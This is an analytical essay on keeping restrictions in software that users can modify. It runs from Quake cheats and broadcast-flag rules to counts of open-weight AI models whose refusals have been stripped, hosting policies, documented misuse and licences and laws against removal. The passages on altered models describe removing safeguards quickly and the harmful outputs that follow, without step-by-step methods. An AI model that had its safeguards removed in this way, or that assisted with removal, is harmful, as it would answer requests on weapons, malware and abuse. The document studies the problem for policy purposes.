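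In *The Case of the Quake Cheats*, Raymond (1999) defended open source, arguing that a server should never trust a client and that publishing the code had only exposed a weakness already in the design. Players on Slashdot's *Open Source Quake Causes Cheating?* (1999) likewise recalled older cheats, such as glowing opponents and transparent maps. Raymond proposed that the server send each player only what that player was entitled to see. A modified client can't reveal an opponent's position if the server hasn't sent it.

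Carmack replied that this would work on fast, steady connections but not on the modems of the time, which had delays of 200 to 400 milliseconds. Automatic aiming was harder still to prevent, because it uses only what the player can legitimately see. A server could look for suspiciously good shooting, but Carmack expected that skilled people would eventually be mistaken for machines. Raymond conceded that a closed checking program was a good idea for this kind of game, although he thought the problem was limited to games that depend on split-second reactions.

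Publishing the source code made cheating easier, although the weakness already existed. Carmack called this "a disadvantage of open source games", since many people will cheat if they only have to edit and recompile a file. His closed programs would have made cheating somewhat harder again, but he admitted that somebody could still break them or cheat through the computer's device drivers.

An older game, Netrek, used a similar arrangement. Its servers could admit only approved copies of the client, and an operator could withdraw approval from a copy that someone had broken. Carmack thought this worked partly because few people played Netrek, and that it would have had cheats too if a couple of million people had played it.

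One group tried to secure Quake by withholding the source of its modified version. Slashdot's *John Carmack Enforcing the GPL on Quake Source* (2000) reproduces a statement by the project's leader telling visitors to give up their right to the source before downloading. Carmack had some sympathy for him but enforced the licence, and said the group could legally use separate closed programs instead.

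ezQuake, a later client, used an external security module. JohnNy_cz (2008) announced that the module had failed to detect altered player models, and the developers moved that check into the client. ezQuake's *Changes in 3.0* lists the whole module among the features they later removed.

### Apex Legends leaves Linux

Modern online games run most of their logic on servers, but many also use closed anti-cheat software on the player's machine. Epic Online Services (2021) extended Easy Anti-Cheat to Linux, including support for Windows games that run there through a compatibility layer. In March 2022, Apex Legends, a shooting game from Electronic Arts (EA), began supporting the Steam Deck, a handheld computer that runs Linux.

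EA withdrew that support on 31 October 2024 and blocked Linux altogether. Engadget's *Apex Legends is no longer available for the Steam Deck* (2024) quotes EA's explanation that Linux had become a path for "a variety of impactful exploits and cheats". In GINX TV's *Apex Legends Removes Steam Deck & Linux Support Effective Immediately*, the developers also say that Linux's openness attracted cheaters and made them harder to detect, and that dealing with the growing number of cheats took too much attention for a small platform.

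EA also had trouble telling who was using Linux. Some people disguised Windows cheats as Linux ones, and a community manager quoted in Wishdown's *Apex Legends Loses Steam Deck Support Due To Cheating Concerns* (2024) said that EA had no reliable way to distinguish a real Steam Deck from a cheat made to look like one. Attestation is meant to solve this problem, but EA had no attestation report it could trust, so it blocked all Linux players.

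It's FOSS (2024), a Linux news site, criticised the decision as another lockout. EA had recently done much the same with Battlefield 1, after adding anti-cheat software that runs in the operating system's kernel. The ban also shut out honest players unless they installed Windows on their Steam Decks. EA predicted a meaningful reduction in cheating, but its prediction doesn't establish how much cheating came from Linux or how many cheaters went back to Windows.

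### What the user still needed

The restrictions that lasted depended on something the user did not have. A film player needed a key for each film, and a game client needed a server to accept its connection. The developer could publish the rest of the code because a changed copy could not supply the key or connect if the server refused it. A downloaded image generator and the drone planner need neither a key nor a server.

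Outsiders also can't inspect or repair a closed part, which Mozilla considered a security risk in a browser. Sony's music CDs had already created such a risk in 2005, when their copy-protection system installed hidden software that intercepted all use of the computer's CD drive. Microsoft classified the software as malware and removed it from customers' machines.

Excluding open software can give people a reason to break the protection. The companies behind the DVD required makers of player software to scramble their code, which left Linux users without a player. To watch DVDs, these users had to defeat the protection or switch to Windows. Anderson thinks somebody was then bound to break it eventually, as Johansen did.

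A leaked secret can undo the arrangement at once. Anderson recounts how the buyer of a second-hand computer recovered deleted files from its disk and found a pay-television company's master keys. Enthusiasts used the keys to write software that imitated a subscriber's card. Unlike the real card, the software could be made to ignore the company's order to switch off.

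## Counts of altered AI models in circulation

A downloaded chat model needs no server, and people can alter it and publish the result. Since 2025, academics, journalists and security companies have tried to count these altered models, defined here as models whose learned refusals somebody has removed or weakened.

In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of its report. The Financial Times and a company called Alice also put dangerous requests to altered models, which answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

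The removal tool's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Alice sells AI security services, so it benefits when companies worry about altered models. That incentive gives little reason to doubt the ten-minute test, because laboratory studies had already found that removing safety mechanisms takes few resources. The totals are harder to judge because they come from the tool's author, and the article doesn't explain how he counted.

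### Five counts and what they include

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News the same month, found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. A research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, cited in the report, found that these models outnumbered those altered in other ways.

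Academics had published larger counts the year before. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 1,218 models they had already labelled as lacking safeguards, then used descriptions on Hugging Face to find related models. For example, if a description said that a model had been trained on a dataset of harmful answers, they could infer that it probably lacked safeguards too. This gave them a list of 11,598 models. They tested a random sample of 84 and judged that all belonged on the list.

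But their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on the list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release from the French company Mistral that had no refusal behavior to remove.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards. He found 8,608 repositories, pages that each hold the files of one or sometimes several models. His search words included "roleplay", so the count may include models whose refusals nobody had altered.

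The most detailed count comes from another AI security company, 10a Labs. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched for altered models using dozens of terms in several languages, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. An AI model then sorted the 17,727 candidates and discarded 30 per cent as irrelevant. Nobody checked this sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

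Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, that more than 6,500 models had at least one of three labels for missing safeguards.

| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models inferred to lack safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories found by search words | 8,608 |
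| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories found by search, then sorted by AI | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models altered by one method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models carrying any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The table's counts after March 2026 are lower because they used narrower searches. Only counts from the same study can show a trend. 10a Labs found that uploaders made about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool tested by the Financial Times came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The growth is real, although its measured size depends on the classifier.

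Altered models are still a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, put the total at over 2.9 million in July 2026. Stokel-Walker's figure of 6,500 would be about 0.2 per cent of that.

### Copies and downloads

Most entries in the larger counts are compressed copies of other altered models. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs kept, 8,164 held such copies and 3,471 held newly altered models. The rest were 178 datasets and mergers of several models. In Lin and colleagues' list, about three quarters of the entries were compressed versions.

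Compressed copies make an altered model harder to withdraw, though they add no new ability. If the person who altered the model deletes it, the copies remain on other people's accounts, and sometimes on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had spread to at least one of five other hosting platforms.

Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs data, so a hosting site could affect far more of the supply by acting against them than by pursuing over a thousand original producers. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile or models of one of the three, which had made 936 copies. 10a Labs says those copies persist elsewhere, but it collected its data before the removal and doesn't report checking again afterwards.

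Published download totals differ widely, although downloads might seem a better measure of use than model counts. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for his whole collection. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 per model, which implies a total of about 179 million, nearly a quarter of it from three ordinary Mistral releases.

Even a correct download total would not give the number of users. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine may have to download it again. A server that fetches a new copy every day adds 365 downloads a year. Downloads can also undercount users, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 repositories. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the wider market in open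 models, notes that the public figures are less precise than Hugging Face's internal ones, which exclude repeat downloads.

Sokhansanj compares the 43.1 million downloads he counted with the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In his data, the number of repositories is a poor guide to demand, since those marked as compressed made up 47.5 per cent of the collection but only 10.1 per cent of its downloads.

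A label also does not guarantee that a model will answer every request. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unaltered models with 19.2 per cent. Compliance varied a good deal among the altered models, and size did not predict which of them complied most.

### Hugging Face's content policy

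The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which ConductAtlas archived in August 2026, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The archived version is dated 10 April 2025.

These rules depend on what an uploader designed a model to do. A person who removes every refusal from a general chat model has made it more willing to write malware, but may have wanted the model for fiction or medical questions. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy*, which introduced the rules, explained them largely in terms of consent, both to what users see and to how other people are portrayed. Consent applies readily to a faked nude photograph but is much less useful for judging a model that explains how to break into a computer.

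The platform also reserves the right to act case by case against new risks from machine learning, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria or procedure. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face doesn't restrict such models in advance and acts only when users report them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Of the models Lin and colleagues listed, 16.5 per cent carried the site's warning that they were not for all audiences.

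In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that people could download after accepting some conditions. Other uploaders were still offering models they openly described as built for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

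If the advertising was the reason, an uploader can easily satisfy the rule by renaming the model without changing its weights. GitHub at least says how it judges tools for making fake images. *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists a project's configuration, marketing, documentation, links and user support as factors. Configuration is harder to disguise than a name, although neither may show much about the purpose of a general-purpose model.

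Enforcement has been patchy even where the rule is clear. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described tools for making sexual images of real people, which the consent rule forbids. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded over 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them under pressure from payment processors.

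### Who runs altered models

Nobody can observe most use directly, because the models run on people's own machines. Researchers have instead looked at what uploaders advertise and what programmers build.

Uploaders most often advertised uncensored content in general, doing so for 5,056 of the models that Lin and colleagues examined. They advertised sexual or other adult role-play for 3,446 models and storytelling of that kind for 2,369, compared with 413 for offensive computer security and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. A model could fall into several groups. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers made the security and medical models partly because ordinary models tend to refuse questions on those subjects.

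People who defend computer systems may need working attack code to test whether a network would survive an attack, and a model's refusal to write it blocks them as well as criminals. Alice's chief executive told NPR that models without guardrails can help with security research and with catching bad actors. A researcher at the Homeland Security consortium said that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. These are informed opinions about what the models could do, and neither man gave figures for how often anyone uses them that way.

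Programs on GitHub give a slightly better view of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 that used or recommended an altered model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while security tools and programs for processing documents made up 16 per cent each. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began as existing altered models were becoming easier to install, months before the surge in new ones. Use therefore seems to depend more on how easy the models are to install than on how many are available.

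10a Labs classed 411 of the programs (a quarter) as explicitly malicious, including nine dedicated malware generators, and the rest as ambiguous. The classification is based on each program's apparent purpose and doesn't show that anyone used it against a victim.

### Documented misuse

The strongest evidence of misuse concerns online services. Lin and colleagues inspected network traffic, settings pages and online discussions to learn which models websites were running. They confirmed that 52 sites used models from their list. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One site reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

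Lin and colleagues treat all the sexual role-play services as malicious. Some of these services must offer lawful fiction for adults, but the researchers also found sexual role-play involving children among them.

The evidence on violence and fraud mostly shows what people intended to do. NPR cites a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Alice reports that someone on a crime forum recommended a removal tool to a user who wanted AI for scam calls. Neither NPR nor Alice reports that an attack or a scam followed. Lin and colleagues mention reports that a criminal chatbot sold on underground forums ran on GPT-J, but GPT-J is an early model that was never trained to refuse requests, so there was no such training to remove.

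Researchers at AI Forensics put their own image-editing page on Hugging Face and recorded the requests without producing any pictures, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In a week they received 1,081 requests, of which 73 percent were sexual, although nothing on the page advertised adult use. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor. This is direct evidence of demand for abusive pictures, but only among visitors to one page. It does not show how many people download altered chat models, and an image editor with no filter can carry out such requests without being altered.

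Repository counts can't establish how much harm altered models cause. The harm could be much greater than these cases suggest, since fraud victims rarely learn which software produced the message. It could also be small, if most users want fiction or a chatbot that doesn't lecture them.

### Hosted access

Some companies now run altered models on their own servers and sell access to them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one that offers altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser, chiefly for security testing. At the time of the article, the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

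Free downloads had already weakened the argument that most users lack the skill to remove a safeguard. Hosted access also removes the need for a powerful computer, which matters most for models too large to run at home. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among 529 on a major service that sells access to many companies' models, so this market was very small then.

A hosted model, however, has an operator who can filter requests and close accounts. The service SC Media describes offers a moderation layer that lets customers add their own guardrails. Those guardrails would run on the company's server, out of customers' reach, but customers choose whether to use them.

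## Rules that required software to resist its users, 2003 to 2010

Deleting altered copies of a program from a hosting site doesn't make the original harder to alter. Regulators have sometimes tried to address this with robustness rules, which require manufacturers to build products whose restrictions users cannot easily defeat. Between 2003 and 2010, American regulators applied the idea to televisions and radios, and European officials planned something similar for image editors. All three efforts raised the problem of software that users are free to change.

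### The broadcast flag

As American television went digital, film studios feared that viewers would record films and share the copies online. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, worried that the studios would therefore keep their best material off free television. In November 2003 it adopted *Digital Broadcast Content Protection*, which let stations add a marker called the broadcast flag to their signals. From July 2005, new receivers would have to obey the flag. A receiver that found it could still send the programme to older analogue equipment, but could send a digital copy only through an approved form of protection, and a recording might play only on the device that made it.

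The receiver also had to be robust enough that its restrictions could not be "defeated or circumvented merely by an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". A note to the rule listed screwdrivers and soldering irons as examples of these tools, as well as debuggers and decompilers, which programmers use to examine compiled programs. It excluded tools made specifically to get around the protection. The rule did not define "ordinary user".

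In its full order, the FCC (2003) called the flag a "speed bump" and accepted that a perfect protection system might be impossible. It gave the example of DVDs, on which studios kept releasing films even though software for defeating the protection was already on the internet. The order cites a letter from technology companies that put income from DVD sales and rentals at a record $11.6 billion in 2002, more than cinemas took at the box office. By this measure, a protection system works if publishers keep publishing, even if anyone who looks can find a way past it.

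The commission had not decided whether the rule covered receivers made entirely of software, and it asked for comments. EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) gave the example of GNU Radio, an open-source project run by hobbyists in several countries. GNU Radio could demodulate a television signal, turning radio waves back into data, on an ordinary computer with a fast converter attached. Its developers could have added code to obey the flag, but anyone could have edited that code and recompiled the program, so they could not make the program robust and also publish all of its source.

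The studios thought this objection exaggerated. In a 2002 filing quoted in Boing Boing's *MPAA FCC comments* (2002), they accepted that secure open-source protection would be "a challenge", but said programmers faced the same challenge with any secure application. They later gave firewalls as an example, although a firewall works for the computer's owner and does not have to resist them. They also pointed out that receivers already had to meet many other FCC requirements, but EFF replied that none of those required robustness. For instance, GNU Radio's developers could add a subtitle decoder without having to stop users from changing it.

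EFF also argued that GNU Radio would fail even the lenient ordinary-user test, because most of its users began by downloading and compiling the source code, and many changed it. This argument is strong for a program used mainly by programmers but weaker for one with a simple installer, since most people who install a program that way never look at its source.

The rules did not restrict analogue outputs, older receivers or lower-resolution digital pictures sent to a computer monitor, all of which were much larger gaps than GNU Radio. EFF therefore saw little benefit in regulating software receivers. It also argued that banning publication of their source code would violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

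The FCC had considered requiring broadcasts to be encrypted at the source but rejected the idea because of the cost and delay, and above all because viewers would have had to replace equipment they already owned. The studios did not question encryption's technical effectiveness. Receivers would have needed a secret key to decrypt the broadcasts, and EFF conceded that this kind of secret might make an open-source program tamper-resistant. Without encryption, an open-source receiver had no key that could be withheld from a modified copy.

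The American Library Association and other groups challenged the rule in court, and in 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down because the commission had exceeded its authority. Critics had raised this objection before the commission adopted the rule. The Software Freedom Law Center's *FCC Rules on FOSS and Software-Defined Radio* (2007) summarises the ruling as denying the FCC power over television components unrelated to receiving a signal. Because the court decided the case on the question of authority, it did not settle whether open-source software could ever be robust.

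### Robustness by private contract

The court's decision did not affect similar requirements in private contracts. Seltzer (2010) explained in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* how these could have almost the same effect as a regulation. American law forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted film without the copyright owner's authority. The owner grants that authority through licences that require approved players to be robust. Anyone making a lawful player for locked films therefore has to accept the robustness rules, although no legislature or regulator wrote them.

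Seltzer reviewed the licences for several protection systems and found nearly identical requirements. The protected part of a player could not contain switches or wiring that a user could alter, and the player had to block debuggers and keep its secrets hidden. She concluded that no player for protected media could meet either the free software definition or the open source definition. The broadcast flag was at least a public rule that opponents could challenge in court, and she wanted the private licence terms to get the same scrutiny.

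Her conclusion follows almost directly from the requirements, since open-source licences allow users to change a program and robustness rules require its maker to prevent them from doing so. Locked hardware, such as TiVo's recorders, is a possible exception. Seltzer would not accept this solution, because she thinks the freedom to modify a program has to work in practice, and she writes that "look but don't touch" is not freedom. A manufacturer who disagrees with her could still publish the source under a licence that permits such a lock and rely on the hardware for robustness.

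Seltzer was more concerned about lost inventions than about the licences. Music CDs had no encryption, so small companies and hobbyists could build new kinds of players without asking the record industry. Some features that users wrote, such as audio recording on the iPod, later appeared in commercial products. DVD players improved more slowly, which Seltzer attributed partly to the legal protection of their locks. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because films also take up far more storage than songs, and that alone would have delayed portable players and home libraries for films.

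### Software-defined radio

The FCC had firmer authority over equipment that transmits. In a software-defined radio, a program can change properties of the transmission such as its frequency or power. This makes the radio easy to improve after it leaves the factory, but an altered program could also make it interfere with other people's signals, including those of services that protect lives.

Rules adopted in 2005 required manufacturers to prevent unauthorised changes of this kind in radios whose software they expected others to modify. The network equipment maker Cisco asked the commission to clarify its policy on keeping the security software confidential, and noted that open-source licences may require a company to publish changes to the code.

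The commission responded with *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2007). It recognised that open-source software could lower costs and shorten development, but told manufacturers not to publish the distinctive elements of their security measures if publication would make those measures easier to defeat. A system "wholly dependent on open source elements" would face a "high burden" to show that it was secure enough. The commission added that security measures did not have to be open source, even if they worked alongside open-source software.

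In a paper published on the day the policy took effect, the Software Freedom Law Center, which supports free and open-source projects, took the statement to mean that the rules applied only to manufacturers seeking approval for hardware, and that independent programmers could go on writing and sharing radio software. It argued that the FCC had no power over these programmers in any case, citing the broadcast flag ruling.

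It also addressed the two qualifications in the commission's sentence. "Wholly dependent" excluded systems that were only mostly dependent, and a "high" burden could still be met. On a typical wireless router running Linux, almost none of the open-source code dealt directly with the radio, so a manufacturer could keep control of the small part that did and leave the rest open.

The paper argued less convincingly that publishing the security design would make radios harder to attack. It argued that secrecy would give the manufacturer little lasting protection, because anyone could buy a router, study it for as long as they liked and share what they learned. Publication would let other manufacturers find mistakes. This argument holds for a design that relies on a secret key, but not for a check that the owner can edit.

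The SDR Forum, an industry group, asked the FCC to be neutral between open and proprietary security. It wanted manufacturers free to publish their methods unless they intended to help people break the rules. In January 2010 the commission dismissed the request on procedural grounds, because the group had not commented when Cisco first raised the issue. But the commission explained its policy in *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2010).

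The commission now said explicitly that it did not prohibit open-source security software. All applicants had to prevent unauthorised changes to the radio's transmissions. An applicant using open source would have to show that publishing the code, or the distinctive parts of the security system, would not help anyone defeat it. The commission noted that access could depend on keys, passwords or biometric data. It did not withdraw the phrase "high burden", and it gave no example of a fully open radio that had met that burden.

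A router that runs only software signed with the company's private key might meet this standard, because the published code that checks signatures does not reveal the key. A password that the company gave to the owner would keep strangers out but would not restrict the owner.

Like TiVo's recorder, a router that accepts only signed software prevents its owner from running a modified version of it. GPLv3 would not allow this in a consumer router unless nobody, including the company, could replace the code. But then the company could not send updates, which are one of the main advantages of a software-defined radio.

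The FCC placed fewer restrictions on some skilled users. It continued to exempt amateur radio equipment of this kind from certification, although some changes to amateur transmitters were illegal. It also declined to regulate powerful general-purpose converters that people might use to build a transmitter. Nobody had shown a current problem with such converters, and the one petitioner who raised the issue admitted they were not yet on the market.

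### Banknotes in image editors

Central banks first tried to persuade companies rather than regulate them. As home printers and scanners improved, a working group of 27 central banks and note-printing authorities developed software to recognise banknotes. *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, a 2004 statement from the Bank for International Settlements, reported that several leading hardware and software companies had adopted it voluntarily. An image editor with the software would not open a picture of a protected note. People who needed a picture for a lawful purpose could obtain approved images from the authorities.

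The makers of the image editors Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro received a finished module for detecting currency. They said that using it was optional and that they had no access to its source code or the details of its method. The security researcher Steven Murdoch tested both programs by generating pictures automatically and seeing which ones they rejected. He reported in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) that both switched between accepting and rejecting pictures at the same unusual borderline cases, so they appeared to share the same detector.

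Murdoch found that the image editors did not depend on the pattern of small circles printed on many banknotes, although this was a popular explanation and colour photocopiers did use the pattern. The editors accepted one picture that contained every known example of the pattern, and rejected a nearly identical picture even after he had blanked out the circles. He never got the detector to mistake an ordinary picture for money. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, said it had turned down earlier versions of the detector because they made this mistake too often.

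As with Stable Diffusion's filter, people could still observe the detector's behaviour even though its method was secret. The secrecy also meant that Adobe distributed a restriction its own programmers could not inspect.

In June 2004 the Observer reported that the European Union would draft a law by the end of the year requiring software to detect images of currency. McCullagh (2004), in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*, circulated the article and objected that the plan assumed users could not modify their software and its developers were subject to European law. Neither assumption was likely to hold for GIMP, an open-source image editor. He imagined that GIMP's developers would make the detector an optional component that anyone compiling the program could leave out, and he wasn't sure they would care what a European government demanded.

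GIMP would also have had trouble obtaining a detector. The central banks did not give even Adobe the source code for their detector, so an open-source project could hardly expect to publish it. GIMP's developers could have written their own, but they would have had to reveal which features of a banknote it recognised. They could also have connected GIMP to a closed module, as Mozilla later did with Firefox. But GIMP could open a picture of a banknote without a detector, so users could have removed the module without losing any functionality.

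It is unclear whether the European plan became law or how GIMP's developers responded. The voluntary system shows only that large companies would cooperate. McCullagh's objection was a sensible prediction about open-source developers, but he did not report asking any of them.

### Ordinary users, experts and downloaders

These cases differed in how much resistance they required. The broadcast flag had to withstand an ordinary user. The radio rules required reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised changes, but did not specify how skilled the person making them might be. The central banks' public statement set no standard for how hard the detector should be to remove.

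An open-source program could pass a lenient version of the ordinary-user test if few of its users knew how to edit the code, but it would fail once one of them published a modified copy.

The FCC's list of tools did not require receivers to resist those made specifically for circumvention, so a modified copy published only to defeat the flag might not have counted against the original. But most forks have other purposes. A fork that ignored the flag but also added a better programme guide would look more like a generally available tool, and the rule did not make clear how to classify it. Closed receivers raised the problem less often because outsiders could not easily publish improved versions of them.

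The commission could withdraw its approval of a protection technology that somebody had compromised. EFF thought it would be perverse to do so merely because an expert had defeated it, when the original test had considered only ordinary users. It wanted the commission to require proof that ordinary people could defeat the technology, that this had led to widespread sharing online, and that withdrawing approval would substantially reduce the sharing. The commission would then have considered downloaded tools, but only after they had caused harm.

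Stopping ordinary users works better against some harms than others. It was a poor way to keep films off the internet, because one expert could upload a film and everyone else could watch it without altering a receiver. Counterfeiters each have to print their own notes. The Observer described a cottage industry of people forging notes on home computers, and a detector that discouraged most of them could reduce the number of forgeries even if a few experts removed it. An altered radio mainly affects people within its range, so deterring most owners would also reduce interference. But a single radio could disrupt an emergency service, which gave the FCC a reason to demand more than a deterrent to ordinary users.

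## Licences and laws that forbid removal from AI models

Robustness rules required the makers of receivers and radios to build products that their owners could not easily alter. Nobody has yet made published weights similarly hard to alter. A developer can still forbid people to remove a safeguard, and a legislature can place duties on whoever licenses, hosts or publishes a model. These measures do not make the weights any harder to change, so they depend on somebody finding the person who changed the weights and having some legal power over that person.

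### Licences that restrict use

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion under one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). These licences let anyone use, change and share a model for free, but forbid certain uses, such as harming children. If Ben fine-tunes the model to draw cartoons and gives the result to Carla, he must impose the same restrictions on her, and she must impose them on anyone she gives a copy to.

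Stable Diffusion's licence lists forbidden uses but does not forbid alterations, so someone who switches off the model's filter and makes lawful pictures has kept to the licence. Recent versions of Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models go further and forbid people to intentionally remove safety measures.

Neither kind of licence meets the Open Source Definition, which allows no forbidden uses and no parts that users may not change.

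There is little evidence that developers enforce such terms. Özcan and colleagues think the terms are often hard to enforce, and cite Meta's licence, which prohibited military use but allegedly did not prevent it in China. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to learn of the use, identify the people responsible and sue them in a court whose rulings they would obey.

Licences work against people who can be found and have something to lose. Carmack could enforce the GPL on a group that had modified Quake because the group ran a public project and wanted players. A bank or hospital will probably read a model's licence before using the model, and avoid a copy that breaches the terms. But a person who uploads an altered model under a pseudonym has much less to lose, and the developer can't see who runs it at home.

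Many developers don't try to restrict how their models are used. They publish under ordinary software licences such as MIT and Apache, which, as Özcan and colleagues note, mainly deal with copyright and redistribution rather than particular applications. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits anyone to train away the model's refusals and publish the result. The Apache licence does require people who pass on changed files to add a notice that they changed them. The notice is a legal form of tamper evidence, although it doesn't have to describe the change.

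### California's marking law

California made keeping one safeguard a condition of the licence. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally applied to companies and people whose generative AI system was publicly accessible in the state and had over a million monthly visitors or users. These "covered providers" had to put a hidden mark in every image, video or sound recording their system created. The mark had to identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item, and it had to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

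That last condition is hard to apply to open software. If a publisher's watermark is as easy to remove as the original Stable Diffusion's, the publisher might argue that nothing stronger was feasible. A regulator might answer that the publisher should have built the watermark into the weights, as Stable Signature does.

The Act also covered what happened after a provider licensed its system to somebody else:

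1. The provider had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the hidden mark.
2. If the provider knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change.
3. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

If a company licensed its image generator to a game studio and learned that the studio had removed the mark, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. Each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and every further day counted as a new violation, so a 30-day delay could cost the company $150,000. The studio did not face these daily penalties. If it kept using the system, the Act allowed a court to order it to stop and to pay the other side's legal fees.

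This procedure suits two companies that have a contract and can contact each other. The publisher of a downloadable model usually doesn't know who has altered it, and the duty to revoke began only when the provider knew of the alteration. Even then, revoking a licence doesn't disable the file. The required contract term would also have stopped the release from meeting the Open Source Definition, for the same reason as Meta's ban on removing safety measures. A provider who published under plain MIT or Apache terms would apparently have breached the first duty immediately, since neither licence requires anyone to keep a watermark.

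A 2025 amendment delayed the Act, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a further law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September and rewrote the obligations of licensees, among other things. The 96-hour deadline therefore applied in the Act's first weeks but may have changed since.

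SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that these providers must still add a hidden mark where technically feasible and offer a free tool for checking it. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

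The change could matter a good deal for forks. A volunteer who published an image generator without its watermark and had a few thousand users was previously too small for the Act to cover, but may now be a provider who must include a watermark. A court would have to decide whether somebody who edits another developer's model "produces" a system. The Act still doesn't cover someone who removes the watermark and publishes nothing, because the altered system isn't publicly accessible.

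The 2025 amendment puts a separate duty on hosting sites from 1 January 2027. A site that offers source code or weights for download to Californians, free or for money, may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required marks. Because these sites are where one person's removal reaches everybody else, the duty could achieve more than pursuing individual users. But the word "knowingly" limits it, because a site may have no notice that the watermark is gone unless the uploader advertises it.

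From the same date, large social networks, file-sharing services and search engines must check what people post for standard marks, and may not knowingly remove them. This rule protects marks after a picture leaves the generator, but it does not help with pictures that were never marked.

Only public authorities can enforce the Act, so a woman who finds an unmarked fake photograph of herself online can't use the Act to sue the person who published the altered generator. The Act also covers only marks. A hosting site doesn't breach it by offering a chat model that no longer refuses to write malware.

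### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly requires providers of systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output so that it can be detected as machine-made. California's law does not cover text. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from this one.

For general-purpose models, the Union published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code advises all developers to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor a model once people have downloaded it, the Code encourages those who publish weights to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its weights, reportedly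 committed to the Code. This approach asks developers to consider alteration while they can still withhold or change the model, but it does not make an altered copy harder to produce.

A person who alters a model could in theory take on the developer's duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This test makes sense for a company that retrains a model extensively, but removing refusals takes far too little computation to meet it. The 2,200 GPU hours that Fasano and colleagues spent on GLM-5.3 would exceed a third only if its original training had taken less than 6,600 hours on the same chips, a tiny amount for a large language model.

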